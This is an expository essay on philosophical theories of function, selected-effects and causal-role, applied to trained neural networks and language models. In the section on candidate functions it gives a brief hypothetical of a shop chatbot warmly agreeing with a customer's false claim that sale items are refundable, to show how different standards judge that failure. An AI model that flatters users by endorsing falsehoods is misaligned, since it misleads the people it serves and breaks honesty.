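# What fixes the function of a trained AI system: selected-effects and causal-role theories

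## What a theory of function must explain, and why trained networks are a hard case

The function of a thing is what it is for, as opposed to everything it happens to do. In the usual example, a heart pumps blood and makes a noise at every beat, but only pumping is its function. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about what makes this true, and two kinds of answer dominate the debate. On a *selected-effects* (or *etiological*) theory, a thing's function is the effect of earlier things of its kind that explains why the kind was selected or kept. On a *causal-role* theory, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it.

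The same dispute now extends to artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People make these networks on purpose, as they make clocks, but an automatic training procedure determines how they work inside. What counts as a network working or failing depends on which facts about it fix its function.

A theory of function has three things to explain, and the heart illustrates each of them. The first is the difference between function and accident. *Rethinking Biological Functions*, by Dong and Piccinini, gives an example from the brain. Neurons transmit electrical signals and also produce heat, but only signalling seems to be what they are for. Regularity doesn't explain the difference, since neurons produce heat as dependably as they transmit signals. Usefulness doesn't explain it either. A doctor can diagnose a faulty valve from the noise a heart makes, but making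 noise is still not a function of the heart. Dong and Piccinini also describe a man whose headache sends him to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys his office. The headache saved his life, but nobody would conclude that headaches are for escaping bombs.

A theory must also account for why citing a thing's function seems to explain why the thing is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that calling pumping the heart's function can seem equivalent to saying that hearts are there in order to pump blood. This seems odd, because a heart has to exist before it can pump anything, and causes do not normally come after their effects. Some philosophers do not accept that a function explains a thing's presence, but anyone who denies it must still explain why it so often seems to.

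A theory of function must also explain malfunction. In the encyclopedia's example, Joe's pineal gland, a small gland in the brain, has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin even if it is too damaged to secrete any. That is why the gland counts as malfunctioning, while a kneecap that secretes no melatonin does not. So a thing's function cannot simply be whatever it does or can do. Most philosophers who explain mental content by functions treat the standard that the gland fails to meet as descriptive. On their view, saying that Joe's gland malfunctions reports a fact about it and, without further premises, implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

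### Organisms, artifacts and networks

Nobody designed the heart. If there is a reason why hearts are there, it is that ancestors whose hearts pumped well survived and reproduced, and their descendants inherited hearts of the same kind. An artifact, such as a spoon or a satellite, has a maker who had a purpose in mind. The encyclopedia's example is a computer's trackpad, whose function is to move the cursor because its designer or user intended it for that.

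Philosophers disagree about what gives an artifact its function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists several accounts. Some appeal to the intentions of designers, and others to the practices and goals of users. Others appeal to the artifact's role in a larger system, such as a spam filter's role in managing email, or to its history of selection and use. Artifacts also change their functions more easily than organs do. As *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) notes, nothing in an artifact itself limits it to what its maker intended, so people can use it for new purposes.

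Not every new use creates a new function, however. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare two household products. Play-Doh was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started to play with it, the manufacturer began selling it as a toy and improved it for play, with colours and moulds, so it is now a toy. The makers of WD-40 developed it to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the three philosophers find no good evidence that the company has reworked the basic product for that purpose, and they conclude that it is still a water displacer that happens to lubricate. On their view, a new use creates a new function only if it guides how the thing develops.

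A trained network, like a trackpad, has makers who wanted it for something. But a car engineer can say what each part of an engine is for because she put it there for that reason, and nobody can do this for the parts of a network. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract on what the internal states of AI models represent, says networks differ from ordinary artifacts in this way because their inner workings emerge through training instead of being coded by hand. In this respect the parts are more like organs such as the heart, which have a history in place of a designer, though it is disputed whether training is the right kind of history, a process of selection. Philosophers therefore have two established ways to look for function in a network, through its makers' intentions or through its history, and the two may give different answers.

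The word "function" can mislead here because in mathematics it means a rule that assigns an output to each input, as squaring assigns 9 to 3. Every neural network computes such a rule, and Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, uses this idea as the basis of a framework for evaluating language models. The rule is better called a *mapping*, because it has no purpose and cannot fail. A network that gives wrong answers computes its mapping as exactly as one that gives right answers, but the mappings differ. Knowing the mapping also explains little about why a network behaves as it does. One could in principle write out a whole language model as a single formula, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), but the formula alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context.

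### How a language model is made

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every *token*, or short piece of text, that might come next. It has many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called *weights*, then adds up the results, transforms the sum and passes it on. A large model has billions of weights, and everything it has learned is stored in their values. The weights start out random, so the model's predictions are useless at first.

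The first and longest stage of training is *pretraining*. The training program takes a passage from a very large collection of text and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. It then computes the *loss*, a single number that measures how bad the predictions were. For each token, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For example, if the text reads "the heart pumps blood" and the model has seen the first three words, the loss on "blood" is about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if the model gave it 0.9.

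For each weight, the program then calculates how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger and all the others stayed the same. In a *gradient step*, it moves every weight a tiny distance in whichever direction lowers the loss. After one step, the model would give "blood" a slightly higher probability in that place. The program repeats this process an immense number of times, usually on a batch of many passages. The engineers choose the text, the layout of the network, the loss and the size of the steps, but not the weights, and when training ends they do not know what most of the weights do.

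A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, since both kinds of document exist. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant by changing its weights further. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two methods. Developers train the model on examples of the behaviour they want, or they score the model's own outputs and adjust the weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The second method is a form of *reinforcement learning*. The scores may come from people or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. In a common arrangement, people rank several answers to the same prompt, developers train another network to predict those rankings, and that network scores thousands of new answers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière name helpfulness, harmlessness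 and factual accuracy among the norms that such training serves.

At *deployment* the developers release the model for use. In ordinary use, what a user types affects the reply, but the weights stay fixed. The model writes a reply by drawing one token at random according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The same weights can also do several jobs. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, mentions chatbots, personal assistants, translation, sentiment analysis and document review.

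### Four candidates for a model's function

Four things in this account could fix what the finished model is for. The most familiar is the *designers' intentions*. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* claims that ChatGPT's designers meant it to produce true sentences relevant to particular queries, and that this gives its sentences a truth-value even though the program has no intentions of its own. On this view, a chatbot is for giving true and relevant answers.

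If the *training loss* fixes the function instead, a chatbot's function is to predict the next token. Shanahan (2022) comes close to this view in *Talking About Large Language Models*, where he says that the bare model has a "highly specific, well-defined function", which is to indicate what words are likely to come next. He adds that this remains true after post-training. Grzankowski and colleagues think this description leaves too much out. They imagine one system trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the baseball system can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg.

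On another view, the *post-training targets* fix a model's function. Fine-tuning and human ratings reshape the model for a new job and so change its function, much as Play-Doh's manufacturer turned a wallpaper cleaner into a toy. A chatbot's function would then be to answer questions to its users' satisfaction, or to do whatever else the later training rewarded. Post-training also has a loss, so this view and the token-prediction view disagree about which stage of training fixes the function.

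The remaining candidate is the *role the model plays in use*. On this view, a chatbot that a shop puts on its website to handle returned goods has the function of handling returns, whatever its developers intended and whatever its training rewarded. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* defends a broader, related view, on which an AI system's *deployment function* is to do whatever agents design, deploy or use it to do. Because this definition includes designers as well as users, it leaves open what the system's function is when they want different things.

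*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* points out that the objectives of training, deployment, an institution and a user may all differ. Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that sale items are refundable, which is false, and the chatbot warmly agrees. It has failed by the standard of its designers, who intended it to produce true answers. It may have done well as a next-token predictor, if agreement is a likely continuation of such an exchange. Raters who like an agreeable tone may have rewarded this behaviour. The shop will call it a fault because it now has an angry customer. Grzankowski and colleagues think such cases involve more than a dispute about labels, because what people expect of a system depends on what they take it to be. They argue that it is hard to see how anyone could blame a model for biased output if it only predicts tokens, whereas an adviser has to meet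 the standards for advice.

### The model and its parts

All four candidates so far concern the model as a whole. One can also ask what a component inside it is for, and the answer may be quite different. Rabiza, in a preprint on explaining opaque AI systems, lists the kinds of component researchers look for: neurons, layers, patterns of activation, and *circuits*, which are small sets of components that together carry out an identifiable step of the processing. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe networks, similar to language models, that were trained only on the moves of a board game. Researchers found internal states in these networks that encode the position on the board and affect the output. The whole network predicts the next move, but the function of such an internal state, if it has one, is to keep track of the board.

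Biologists ascribe functions mostly to parts. They ask what the heart is for, but seldom what the horse is for. With artifacts, people begin from the whole, since the owner of a clock wants to know the time and may never have seen a gear. An argument that begins with natural selection and ends with a chatbot can therefore shift from the function of parts to the function of the whole. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, first say that a particular configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss during training, and then speak of the functions that the model was selected to perform. The claim about weights could be true even if the model as a whole had a different function, just as a gear can have the function of turning another gear in a clock that is for telling the time.

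It is not always clear what the whole is, either. Shanahan insists on separating the bare language model from the chatbot built around it, although people call both "large language models". Newer systems add search, external memory and the ability to run code, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the base model, a planning module or the entire assembly carries meaning in such a system. The same doubt applies to functions. The shop's chatbot may have the function of handling returns, while the model inside it, which also serves a translation company, may have no function that specific.

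People's intentions can more easily give a function to a whole AI system than to its parts. Hurshman (2024) argues that the components of an opaque network do not have functions derived from anyone's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what those components do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies in its abstract that a component can have a function through what it contributes to the job that people give the whole system, even if nobody knows the component exists.

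## Selected-effects theories: function fixed by history

In an article of 1973 called "Functions", the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts meet both conditions for pumping. They are there because they pump blood, and blood circulates because they are there. Making a noise fails the first condition, since hearts are not there because they make it. Oxygen is in the bloodstream because it combines with haemoglobin, the protein that carries it, yet combining with haemoglobin is not what the oxygen is for. Wright's second condition rules it out as a function, because the combining is how oxygen gets into the blood and so is not a result of its being there.

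Wright had forerunners. According to Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, the French philosopher Goblot held at the start of the twentieth century that functions are selected effects, and counted both natural selection and intelligent design as selection. Amundson and Lauder find hints of the idea in biologists of the 1960s and 1970s. But Wright's article changed the debate. Twenty years later, Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity*, judged that much of the literature since then had been refining Wright's idea, even where its writers denied it.

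Many of the refinements responded to counterexamples. The best known is in Boorse's *Wright on Functions* (1976). A laboratory hose carrying chlorine gas to a laser springs a leak. A scientist notices the leak, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The gas escapes because the leak is there, and the leak is still there because the escaping gas stopped the scientist from sealing it. Both of Wright's conditions hold, but nobody thinks that the leak's function is to release gas.

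The trouble is the word "because". One could take "hearts are there because they pump blood" to mean that earlier hearts pumped blood and that this is why there are hearts now. Millikan (1989) points out in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that Wright refused to reduce his formula to a claim about the past. She objects that he never explains how a truth about what hearts do now could cause them to be there now. Later selected-effects theorists adopt the historical reading. It removes the appearance of backward causation, because the pumping that explains a heart came before that heart. It also avoids assigning a function to the leak, which does not descend from earlier leaks that released gas.

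If the biologists whom Garson cites are right, zebra stripes deter biting flies, and striped zebras therefore left more offspring than plain ones. On the historical reading, deterring flies is then the function of stripes, and it explains why zebras in general have them. Garson doubts that selection can explain why one particular zebra is striped, which seems to be a matter of its inheritance and development.

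### Millikan's proper functions

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the most elaborate version of the theory in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, and defended its appeal to history in a 1989 paper. She calls a function fixed by history a *proper function*, which a thing can have directly or by derivation.

A thing has F as a direct proper function if it was copied, directly or through other copies, from earlier things that did F, if it exists because they did F, and if the copied features helped them do it. Copying here means, roughly, that if the original had been different, the copy would have been different in the same way. Things that descend from one another by copying form a *reproductively established family*. For example, people say "green" because they have heard others say it, and the habit survives because speakers have successfully used the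 word to tell hearers about a colour.

The theory needs an extra step for hearts, since no heart is a copy of another heart. Parents pass on copies of genes, and the genes help to build hearts. Millikan therefore adds higher-order families, whose members are things that copied items have the function of producing. A child's heart belongs to the same family as its ancestors' hearts because copied genes built all of them, and those genes are still around because earlier hearts pumped blood.

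None of these conditions concerns what a thing can do now, so the theory allows for malfunction. A diseased heart that cannot pump still exists because ancestral hearts pumped, so it has the function of pumping and is defective. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, which are also matters of history. A function need not even be something that things of the kind usually achieve. Millikan's example is sperm, which have the function of fertilising eggs although hardly any of them do.

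Millikan argues that theories based on a thing's present properties cannot explain defects. Resemblance to working can openers, for example, doesn't explain why a broken one is still a can opener. Resemblance isn't enough, since driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one. It isn't necessary either, since a can opener built on a wholly new principle may look like no other and still be a can opener, even if it fails to open cans.

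Millikan argues that defining function as what a thing's present properties would lead it to do under normal conditions still relies on history, because history is needed to say which conditions are normal. If they are the average conditions for things of that kind, then launching every mouse but one into outer space would make space normal for the remaining mouse, and its main "normal" disposition would be to explode. If they are the conditions in which mice do best, they include a world without cats. She concludes that normal conditions for a mouse have to be something like those in which the dispositions of past mice actually helped them to survive.

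So far the theory covers only things whose predecessors did the same job. Millikan extends it to new things using *relational* functions. Her standard example is a chameleon. Suppose that its colour change is for camouflage, which biologists dispute. The mechanism in the skin then has the direct proper function of producing a colour that matches whatever the animal is sitting on. When the chameleon sits on a particular green and brown plant, the mechanism acquires an *adapted proper function*, to produce that particular pattern. The pattern itself has a *derived proper function*, to hide the animal from predators. Even if no chameleon has shown this pattern before, the pattern inherits its function from the mechanism, which has a history of selection.

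Honeybee dances work in the same way. Roloff uses them in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* to show which functions pass from a producer to its product. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance that indicates where the nectar is. The mechanism behind the dancing has the functions of producing a dance that corresponds to the nectar's location, making other bees fly there, and bringing in food. If the nectar lies to the southeast, the dance has the derived functions of making other bees fly southeast and bringing in food. It does not have the function of producing a dance, because a product inherits only the functions that its producer performs through it.

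Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, thinks that distinguishing direct from derived functions leaves the theory with two unrelated notions under one name, since direct functions come from a history of selection and derived ones from the activity of some mechanism. Roloff replies that a derived function is a relational direct function described for a particular case, so both come from the same history of selection. Roloff's view is more convincing, at least in the case of a chameleon's skin. If the skin mechanism is for matching the background, then on a particular plant it is for producing the pattern that matches that plant. A new thing can have a derived function only if whatever produced it already had a function.

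### Neander and the meaning of biologists' words

The Australian philosopher Karen Neander developed a simpler version of the theory that applies only to organisms. In her 1991 definition, which Buller quotes, the function of a part is whatever parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and that caused natural selection to favour the genes that produce the part.

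Neander and Millikan agree about the function of hearts but disagree about what a definition of function is meant to do. Millikan offers a *theoretical definition*, like the statement that water is H2O. It identifies what underlies the cases that people call functions, whatever they have in mind when they use the word. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), defends the theory by *conceptual analysis*, working out what users of a term mean by it. She claims that when modern biologists speak of a part's proper function, they mean the effect for which natural selection selected it.

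Several critics had already objected that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart in the seventeenth century, before anyone had heard of natural selection. For Millikan this is no objection, since people could also recognise water before they knew its chemistry. Neander can answer that she is analysing biologists' current concept, and that Harvey's may have been different. Her position is still more vulnerable than Millikan's, because evidence about how biologists talk could refute it. Garson reports that some philosophers of biology reject the theory because they think evolutionary biologists do not generally appeal to past selection when they attribute functions.

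In later work Neander allowed that the life sciences also use a second, thinner notion of function. Saying that the kneecap has the function of allowing the knee to extend may mean only that its structure makes this possible. In that sense, a crushed kneecap has changed and no longer allows what it did before, but it does not malfunction. Neander's analysis concerns the richer sense, which distinguishes functions from accidents and malfunctions. The analysis is hard to test against biologists' usage because they do not always indicate which sense they intend.

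### Traits that have lost their use

Ostriches have wings partly because their remote ancestors flew. If any past selection were enough to give a trait a function, ostrich wings would be for flying, and every ostrich's wings would be defective. Godfrey-Smith proposed the usual remedy in a 1994 paper, *A Modern History Theory of Functions*. On his account, a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has maintained it in the recent past. Ostrich wings lost the function of flying when selection stopped maintaining them for flight. Penguins' flippers, which also descend from wings used in flight, are now for diving.

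One has to decide what counts as recent. Paul Griffiths, a philosopher of biology, suggested at about the same time that the relevant period is long enough for a useless trait to have begun to shrink, given the mutation rate and population size. The period therefore depends on facts about the species rather than a fixed number of years. But if no mutants lacking a useful trait have appeared recently, selection has had no alternatives to act on, and the trait may seem to have lost its function although it is as useful as ever.

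Capraru also objects that flight among remote ancestors remains one of the causes of ostrich wings, and that no one has explained how a trait can lack a function whose past performance helps explain its existence. Restricting function to recent selection correctly implies that ostrich wings are not for flight. But if functions matter because they explain why things exist, the restriction needs a further reason to ignore older selection. Godfrey-Smith's best answer is probably that biologists distinguish why a trait first spread from why it persists, and that function concerns persistence. If training counts as selection, Godfrey-Smith's restriction also matters for artificial networks, because later training could then replace a function that earlier training conferred.

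### Selection without reproduction

In trial-and-error learning, as in natural selection, a thing's effects can explain why it is there. A caged animal that runs, jumps and pulls a lever, but gets food only from the lever, comes to pull it more often. Millikan already held that such learning creates functions, because she regarded each pull of the lever as a copy of earlier ones. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, finds it more natural to say that the animal keeps one behavioural disposition and loses others. On that description nothing has to reproduce, and requiring copying for a function looks arbitrary.

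His main example is competition between *synapses*, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. At birth, several neurons connect to each of a rat's muscle fibres. Two weeks later only one does, because the synapses compete and the losers withdraw. In the 1960s, researchers found a similar process in the brains of kittens. When they covered one eye from birth for some months, most neurons in the visual part of the brain came to respond only to the open eye, even after the cover came off. Kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept neurons that responded to both, so lack of use alone cannot explain the change. The active synapses must have driven out the inactive ones.

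A surviving synapse outlasted its rivals because it carried visual information, but it did not reproduce. Garson therefore defines a trait's function as an activity that caused the trait to reproduce more, or persist better, than alternatives within a population. He argues that differential persistence has every feature that made natural selection attractive as a source of functions. It distinguishes the synapse's function from its accidental effects, explains why the synapse is there, and allows the synapse to malfunction later. He thinks anyone who accepts the older theory for these reasons should accept the generalized one.

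Not every change in a brain creates a function on this theory. According to *Hebb's rule*, when one neuron often activates another, both change so that they are more likely to be active together in future. Garson holds that this alone creates no function, because it involves no competition and hence no selection, and that at most it strengthens existing functions. This restriction matters for artificial networks, whose training also works by adjusting connections. Philosophers such as Nicholas Shea and Patrick Butlin have extended the theory to learning in their own ways.

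Some philosophers think the generalized theory is unnecessary. Brandon Conley argues that Millikan's derived functions already cover synapses, because the brain's capacity to select among them itself evolved. Garson and David Papineau reply with the example of addictive drugs. Nicotine and amphetamines release dopamine, the chemical that normally reinforces rewarding behaviour, whether or not they benefit the animal. The resulting brain structures lead the animal to seek the drug, and Garson and Papineau argue that this function cannot derive from the normal learning system. Roloff answers that a derived function requires only that the product come about in roughly the normal way, and that reinforcement by dopamine is roughly normal even when a drug triggers it.

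The two theories do assign the drug-seeking structure different functions, though. On the generalized theory, its function is to obtain the drug, because obtaining the drug caused the structure to persist. On Millikan's, its function derives from whatever reinforcement evolved to achieve. Harriet Fagerberg objects that the generalized theory therefore allows one trait to have contrary functions, such as an evolved function of pursuing food and a learned one of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of food. Garson accepts this consequence and adds that the traditional theory shares it whenever selection among individuals and selection among groups favour different things.

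### Which collections count as populations

If selection does not require reproduction, selected-effects theories may assign functions to things that do not seem to have them. On a beach with hard and soft rocks, the soft ones wear away and the hard ones remain. Hardness explains why the remaining rocks are there, but resisting the waves is not its function, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson's first reply was that the rocks do not form a population, because how fast one erodes makes no difference to the others. The leak in the hose would lack a function for a similar reason, because it does not compete with other leaks.

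Neander then asked about rocks in a pile, where the harder ones grind down the softer. To exclude them, Garson borrowed a measure called *linkage* from John Matthewson. Linkage is the number of pairs of individuals that affect each other's prospects, divided by the number of possible pairs. Ten rocks stacked in a triangle have 18 such pairs out of a possible 45, which gives a linkage of 0.4, so the pile is not much like a population. Among synapses competing for one muscle fibre, linkage is close to 1, because the success of one means failure for the rest.

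Critics soon described cases in which rocks interact more. Peter Schulte imagined boulders smashing into one another as they roll down a mountain, and Conley put the rocks in a tumbling machine, where every rock eventually hits every other. In a later paper, Garson concedes that his definition admitted such cases. Schulte proposed requiring competition, in which one individual harms another's chances by doing the same things that improve its own. This excludes the rocks, because a hard rock gains nothing by grinding a soft one. Garson thinks this requirement is still too loose, since an animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms others as it helps itself, without competing with them.

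Garson now requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects through their use of a common resource, either by using it up or by helping one another get it. Animals at a water hole meet this condition, but rocks in a tumbler do not. Each new condition does seem chosen to exclude the rocks. Garson replies that a theoretical definition should respect the broad pattern of biologists' judgments, and biologists attribute functions to organs and behaviour but not to rocks or hurricanes. He also argues that the condition makes functions mind-independent, whereas a population defined as a region on a map depends on who draws the boundary. The traditional theory also has to explain why some products of selection have no functions, since clay crystals can apparently reproduce and undergo a kind of selection.

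### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and that, by coincidence, the tree's molecules rearrange themselves into an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson did. Something in his chest pumps blood, but it wasn't copied from anything, and no earlier organ's pumping explains why it is there. On a selected-effects theory, his "heart" therefore has no function and would not be malfunctioning if it stopped, which many people find absurd.

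Millikan had considered an accidental double of this kind herself, and she accepts that its parts would have no functions. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which can deceive competent speakers without being gold. In the actual world, nothing nearly as complex and well organised as a person has ever existed without the right kind of history, so present organisation is excellent evidence of function. But it is only evidence, as red litmus paper is only evidence of acidity. She adds that nothing in the double could be defective, because its parts aren't supposed to do anything.

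The reply is persuasive only if one accepts that a definition of function should work like the definition of gold. Chemists found a hidden structure that gold has and fool's gold lacks, which explains why the two behave differently. A real heart and Swampman's have the same structure and will behave alike from now on, so the difference in their pasts explains only why each of them is there. Whether this is enough depends on whether one wants functions mainly to explain why a part is present or how the body works.

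The generalized and traditional theories also differ on Swampman. Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, holds that Swampman can have justified beliefs, that such beliefs depend on functions, and that the generalized theory can reconcile these claims. Selection among Swampman's synapses could begin as soon as he started to use his brain, and the synapses that survived would acquire functions within his lifetime. His heart would not acquire a function this way, because it has no competitors.

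Similarly, a random-number generator could conceivably produce exactly the weights of a finished chatbot. The two networks would give the same probabilities for every text, so no test of their present behaviour could tell them apart. But if training gives components functions by selection, only the trained network's components would have functions.

### Can a broken part belong to a selected kind?

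Paul Sheldon Davies, who thinks that the only functions are causal-role functions, argued in *Malfunctions* (2000) and a 2001 book that selected-effects theories cannot explain how a part with a history of selection can malfunction. He reasoned that selection favours things that have some useful capacity over things that lack it, so the kind of heart that selection favoured is the kind that can pump. A heart that cannot pump does not belong to that kind, so it does not have that kind's function and cannot malfunction.

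If the argument works, it removes the theory's main advantage over its rivals. But it depends on defining the selected kind by the capacity that selection favoured. Millikan defines the family by ancestry instead. On her account, something is a member if the way it came about approximates, to some degree, the way members normally come about, so malformed hearts are still hearts. Neander and Alex Rosenberg likewise grouped traits into lineages, dividing a lineage where selection pressures changed. A deformed heart belongs to the same lineage as healthy hearts, and selection for pumping maintained that lineage.

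Davies can still ask why a norm that comes from the successful members should apply to those without the capacity that made the others successful. Defenders answer that the successful members explain why the defective one exists. A child with a malformed heart has that heart because the child inherited genes that survived thanks to the pumping of ancestral hearts. This is enough if one already accepts that functions explain why things are there. The weak point is Millikan's phrase "in some undefined degree". At some point a lump of tissue is too deformed to count as a heart, and the theory doesn't specify where. But the boundary between a defective heart and tissue that isn't a heart is hardly sharp in medicine either.

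The objection applies less to parts that last without reproducing. A synapse that outlasted its rivals because it carried visual information went through selection itself. If disease later stops it from carrying signals, the past success was still its own, so nobody has to show that it belongs to the same kind as some successful ancestor.

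## Causal-role theories: function fixed by present contribution

Cummins (1975) published the standard account of causal-role functions, the only kind that Davies accepts, in *Functional Analysis*. The paper appeared two years after Wright's article and before Millikan's and Neander's theories.

Cummins starts from the way people explain complicated abilities. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine on it can do a simpler task and the tasks are done in the right order. A worker can do many other things, but his function on the line is the task we cite to explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes two products and his task contributes to only one, he has a function relative to that product but not the other.

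The general definition has the same shape. Take a system s, one of its parts x, and an analysis A that explains how s is able to do something, ψ. Relative to A, the function of x in s is to φ when two conditions hold:

1. x is able to φ in s.
2. A explains s's ability to ψ appropriately and adequately, and does so partly by citing x's ability to φ in s.

In the case of the heart, s is the circulatory system, ψ is carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body, and φ is pumping. Nobody mentions the analysis when talking about hearts because everyone has the same one in mind, and Cummins thinks this is why "the heart functions as a pump" sounds true without qualification. "The heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds false because nobody cites the noise to explain anything the body can do. If psychologists found, say, that people need the regular thump of their own hearts to stay calm, the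 sentence would no longer sound odd.

On this definition, an organism has a function only as part of something larger, such as a hive or an ecosystem. Likewise, a language model considered by itself would have parts with functions but no function of its own. It would have one function as part of the shop's service for handling returns and another as part of a translation company's service.

### Why a part is there

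Cummins's definition does not explain why hearts exist, and he thinks a scientific account of function should not try to. He argues mainly against two earlier philosophers, Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, who treated functional explanation as a kind of deduction. From the fact that blood circulates, one would deduce that there is a heart. Hempel saw that the deduction fails, because some other pump could do the same work. Nagel tried to repair it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, he held that ascribing the function of pumping to the heart means that organisms with circulation pump blood only if they have a heart. Cummins answers that surgeons have kept blood moving with artificial pumps. Adding "in normal circumstances" does not help either, because Cummins's left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood,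 yet he doesn't need it for that as long as the right one is healthy.

Even a valid deduction would not be an explanation. One can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain its height. Similarly, biologists can infer from photosynthesis that a plant contains chlorophyll, because chlorophyll is part of the best explanation of photosynthesis. Cummins suspects that philosophers mistook this inference for an explanation of why the chlorophyll is there.

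Cummins allows an exception for artifacts. If someone asks why there is a rod in the middle of a sundial, "to cast a shadow that shows the time" is a good answer, because it gives the maker's reason for putting the rod there. Suppose instead that what looks like a rod is a fragment of a ruined building that happened to fall upright into a mosaic, and that local people have told the time by it for centuries. Cummins agrees that the fragment's function is to tell the time, but that function does not explain why the fragment is there.

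Selected-effects theorists would say that natural selection does for hearts what the maker does for the sundial. Cummins anticipated this reply with the example of the contractile vacuole, a tiny sac that single-celled organisms in fresh water use to expel excess water. Some marine species have one too, although they face the opposite problem. Whether an organism has a vacuole depends on the genetic plan it inherits, and mutations change plans regardless of how the change will affect the organism. Selection removes some plans and leaves others but never alters one. Cummins concludes that selection can explain why organisms with vacuoles are still around, but not why those organisms have vacuoles.

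*Functional Analysis and Etiology* argues against Cummins that a structure's function can help to cause its presence, even in evolved organisms. The case is strong when an organ arose in many steps. Selection does not produce the next mutation, but it makes one plan common, which affects how many animals the next mutation can occur in and what it can build on. Without selection for simpler hearts, the mutations behind a modern heart would almost certainly never have come together in one animal. Cummins's argument is stronger about why an individual organism has a structure, and Garson raises a similar doubt about the individual zebra. The argument would not transfer easily to trained networks, because a gradient step changes a network's weights in response to how they performed.

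### When an analysis is worth giving

According to Cummins, some abilities have to be explained by breaking them down into simpler abilities and showing how these work together, as electrical engineers do with circuit diagrams and psychologists with flow charts. Talk of functions belongs to this style of explanation. Other abilities can be explained by a general law, without such an analysis. For example, a cork released under water rises because the water pushes up on it with a force greater than its weight.

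He holds that such an analysis is worth more the simpler the parts' abilities are compared with the ability of the whole, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more complex the organisation that connects them. Analyses of computers do well on all three counts, since they can begin with components that only store ones and zeros and end with a machine that solves logic problems.

For contrast, Cummins describes an analysis of "circulatory noise". Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, these sounds combine into one, and changes in the heart's rate explain changes in the tempo of the combined sound. This is all true, but there is little point in saying that the heart has the function of making a throbbing noise, because the parts and the whole both make sounds and hardly any organisation is involved. Cummins admits that his tests draw no sharp line. Talk of functions makes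 less sense as organisation matters less, and he thinks philosophers have to accept this.

### Too many functions

Critics of Cummins usually object that his definition attributes functions where few people would see any. Millikan notes that clouds would have the function of making rain in the water cycle. Neander makes the same point about the movements of the earth's plates, and the philosopher Elliott Sober about the heart's contribution to the body's weight.

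Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, reply that this objection holds Cummins to a standard that Millikan and Neander reject for their own theories. Both set aside bizarre counterexamples, such as accidental doubles of living things, because they are not analysing the everyday word "function". If Cummins's theory is likewise about a scientific notion, clouds and body weight are counterexamples only if scientists analyse them in this way, and they don't. Cummins's tests show why, since plate movements are not obviously simpler than earthquakes, and a heart adds to the body's weight in the same way that a stone would.

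The two writers, a philosopher and a biologist, are thinking of the study of how bones and muscles work. One of their examples is a fish with a crushing jaw. If a single muscle forces two bones together, saying that its function is to close the jaw explains very little. But suppose that the jaw rolls and grinds in three dimensions, and that the muscle is far too weak to crush anything. Instead, it pulls one bone into a supporting position at the right moment in the cycle. An analysis that shows this explains a good deal. The anatomist may have picked the jaw because the fish eats snails, but the analysis does not depend on that. If the fish also turns out to use its jaw to make mating sounds, the anatomist may test the muscle in new situations, but its role in crushing stays the same.

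Dong and Piccinini think the theory still cannot separate a neuron's signalling from the heat it produces, since both are causal roles. Cummins has a partial answer. Neurons warm the brain only in that each gives off a little heat, so an analysis of brain-warming is about as uninformative as the analysis of circulatory noise. But his tests measure only how complex and informative an analysis is, and a good analysis of a tumour's spread would also be complex, citing the abilities of many kinds of cell and molecule. Relative to that analysis, growing new blood vessels to feed the tumour is a function. Many people would call this a role but not a function, if a function is what something is for.

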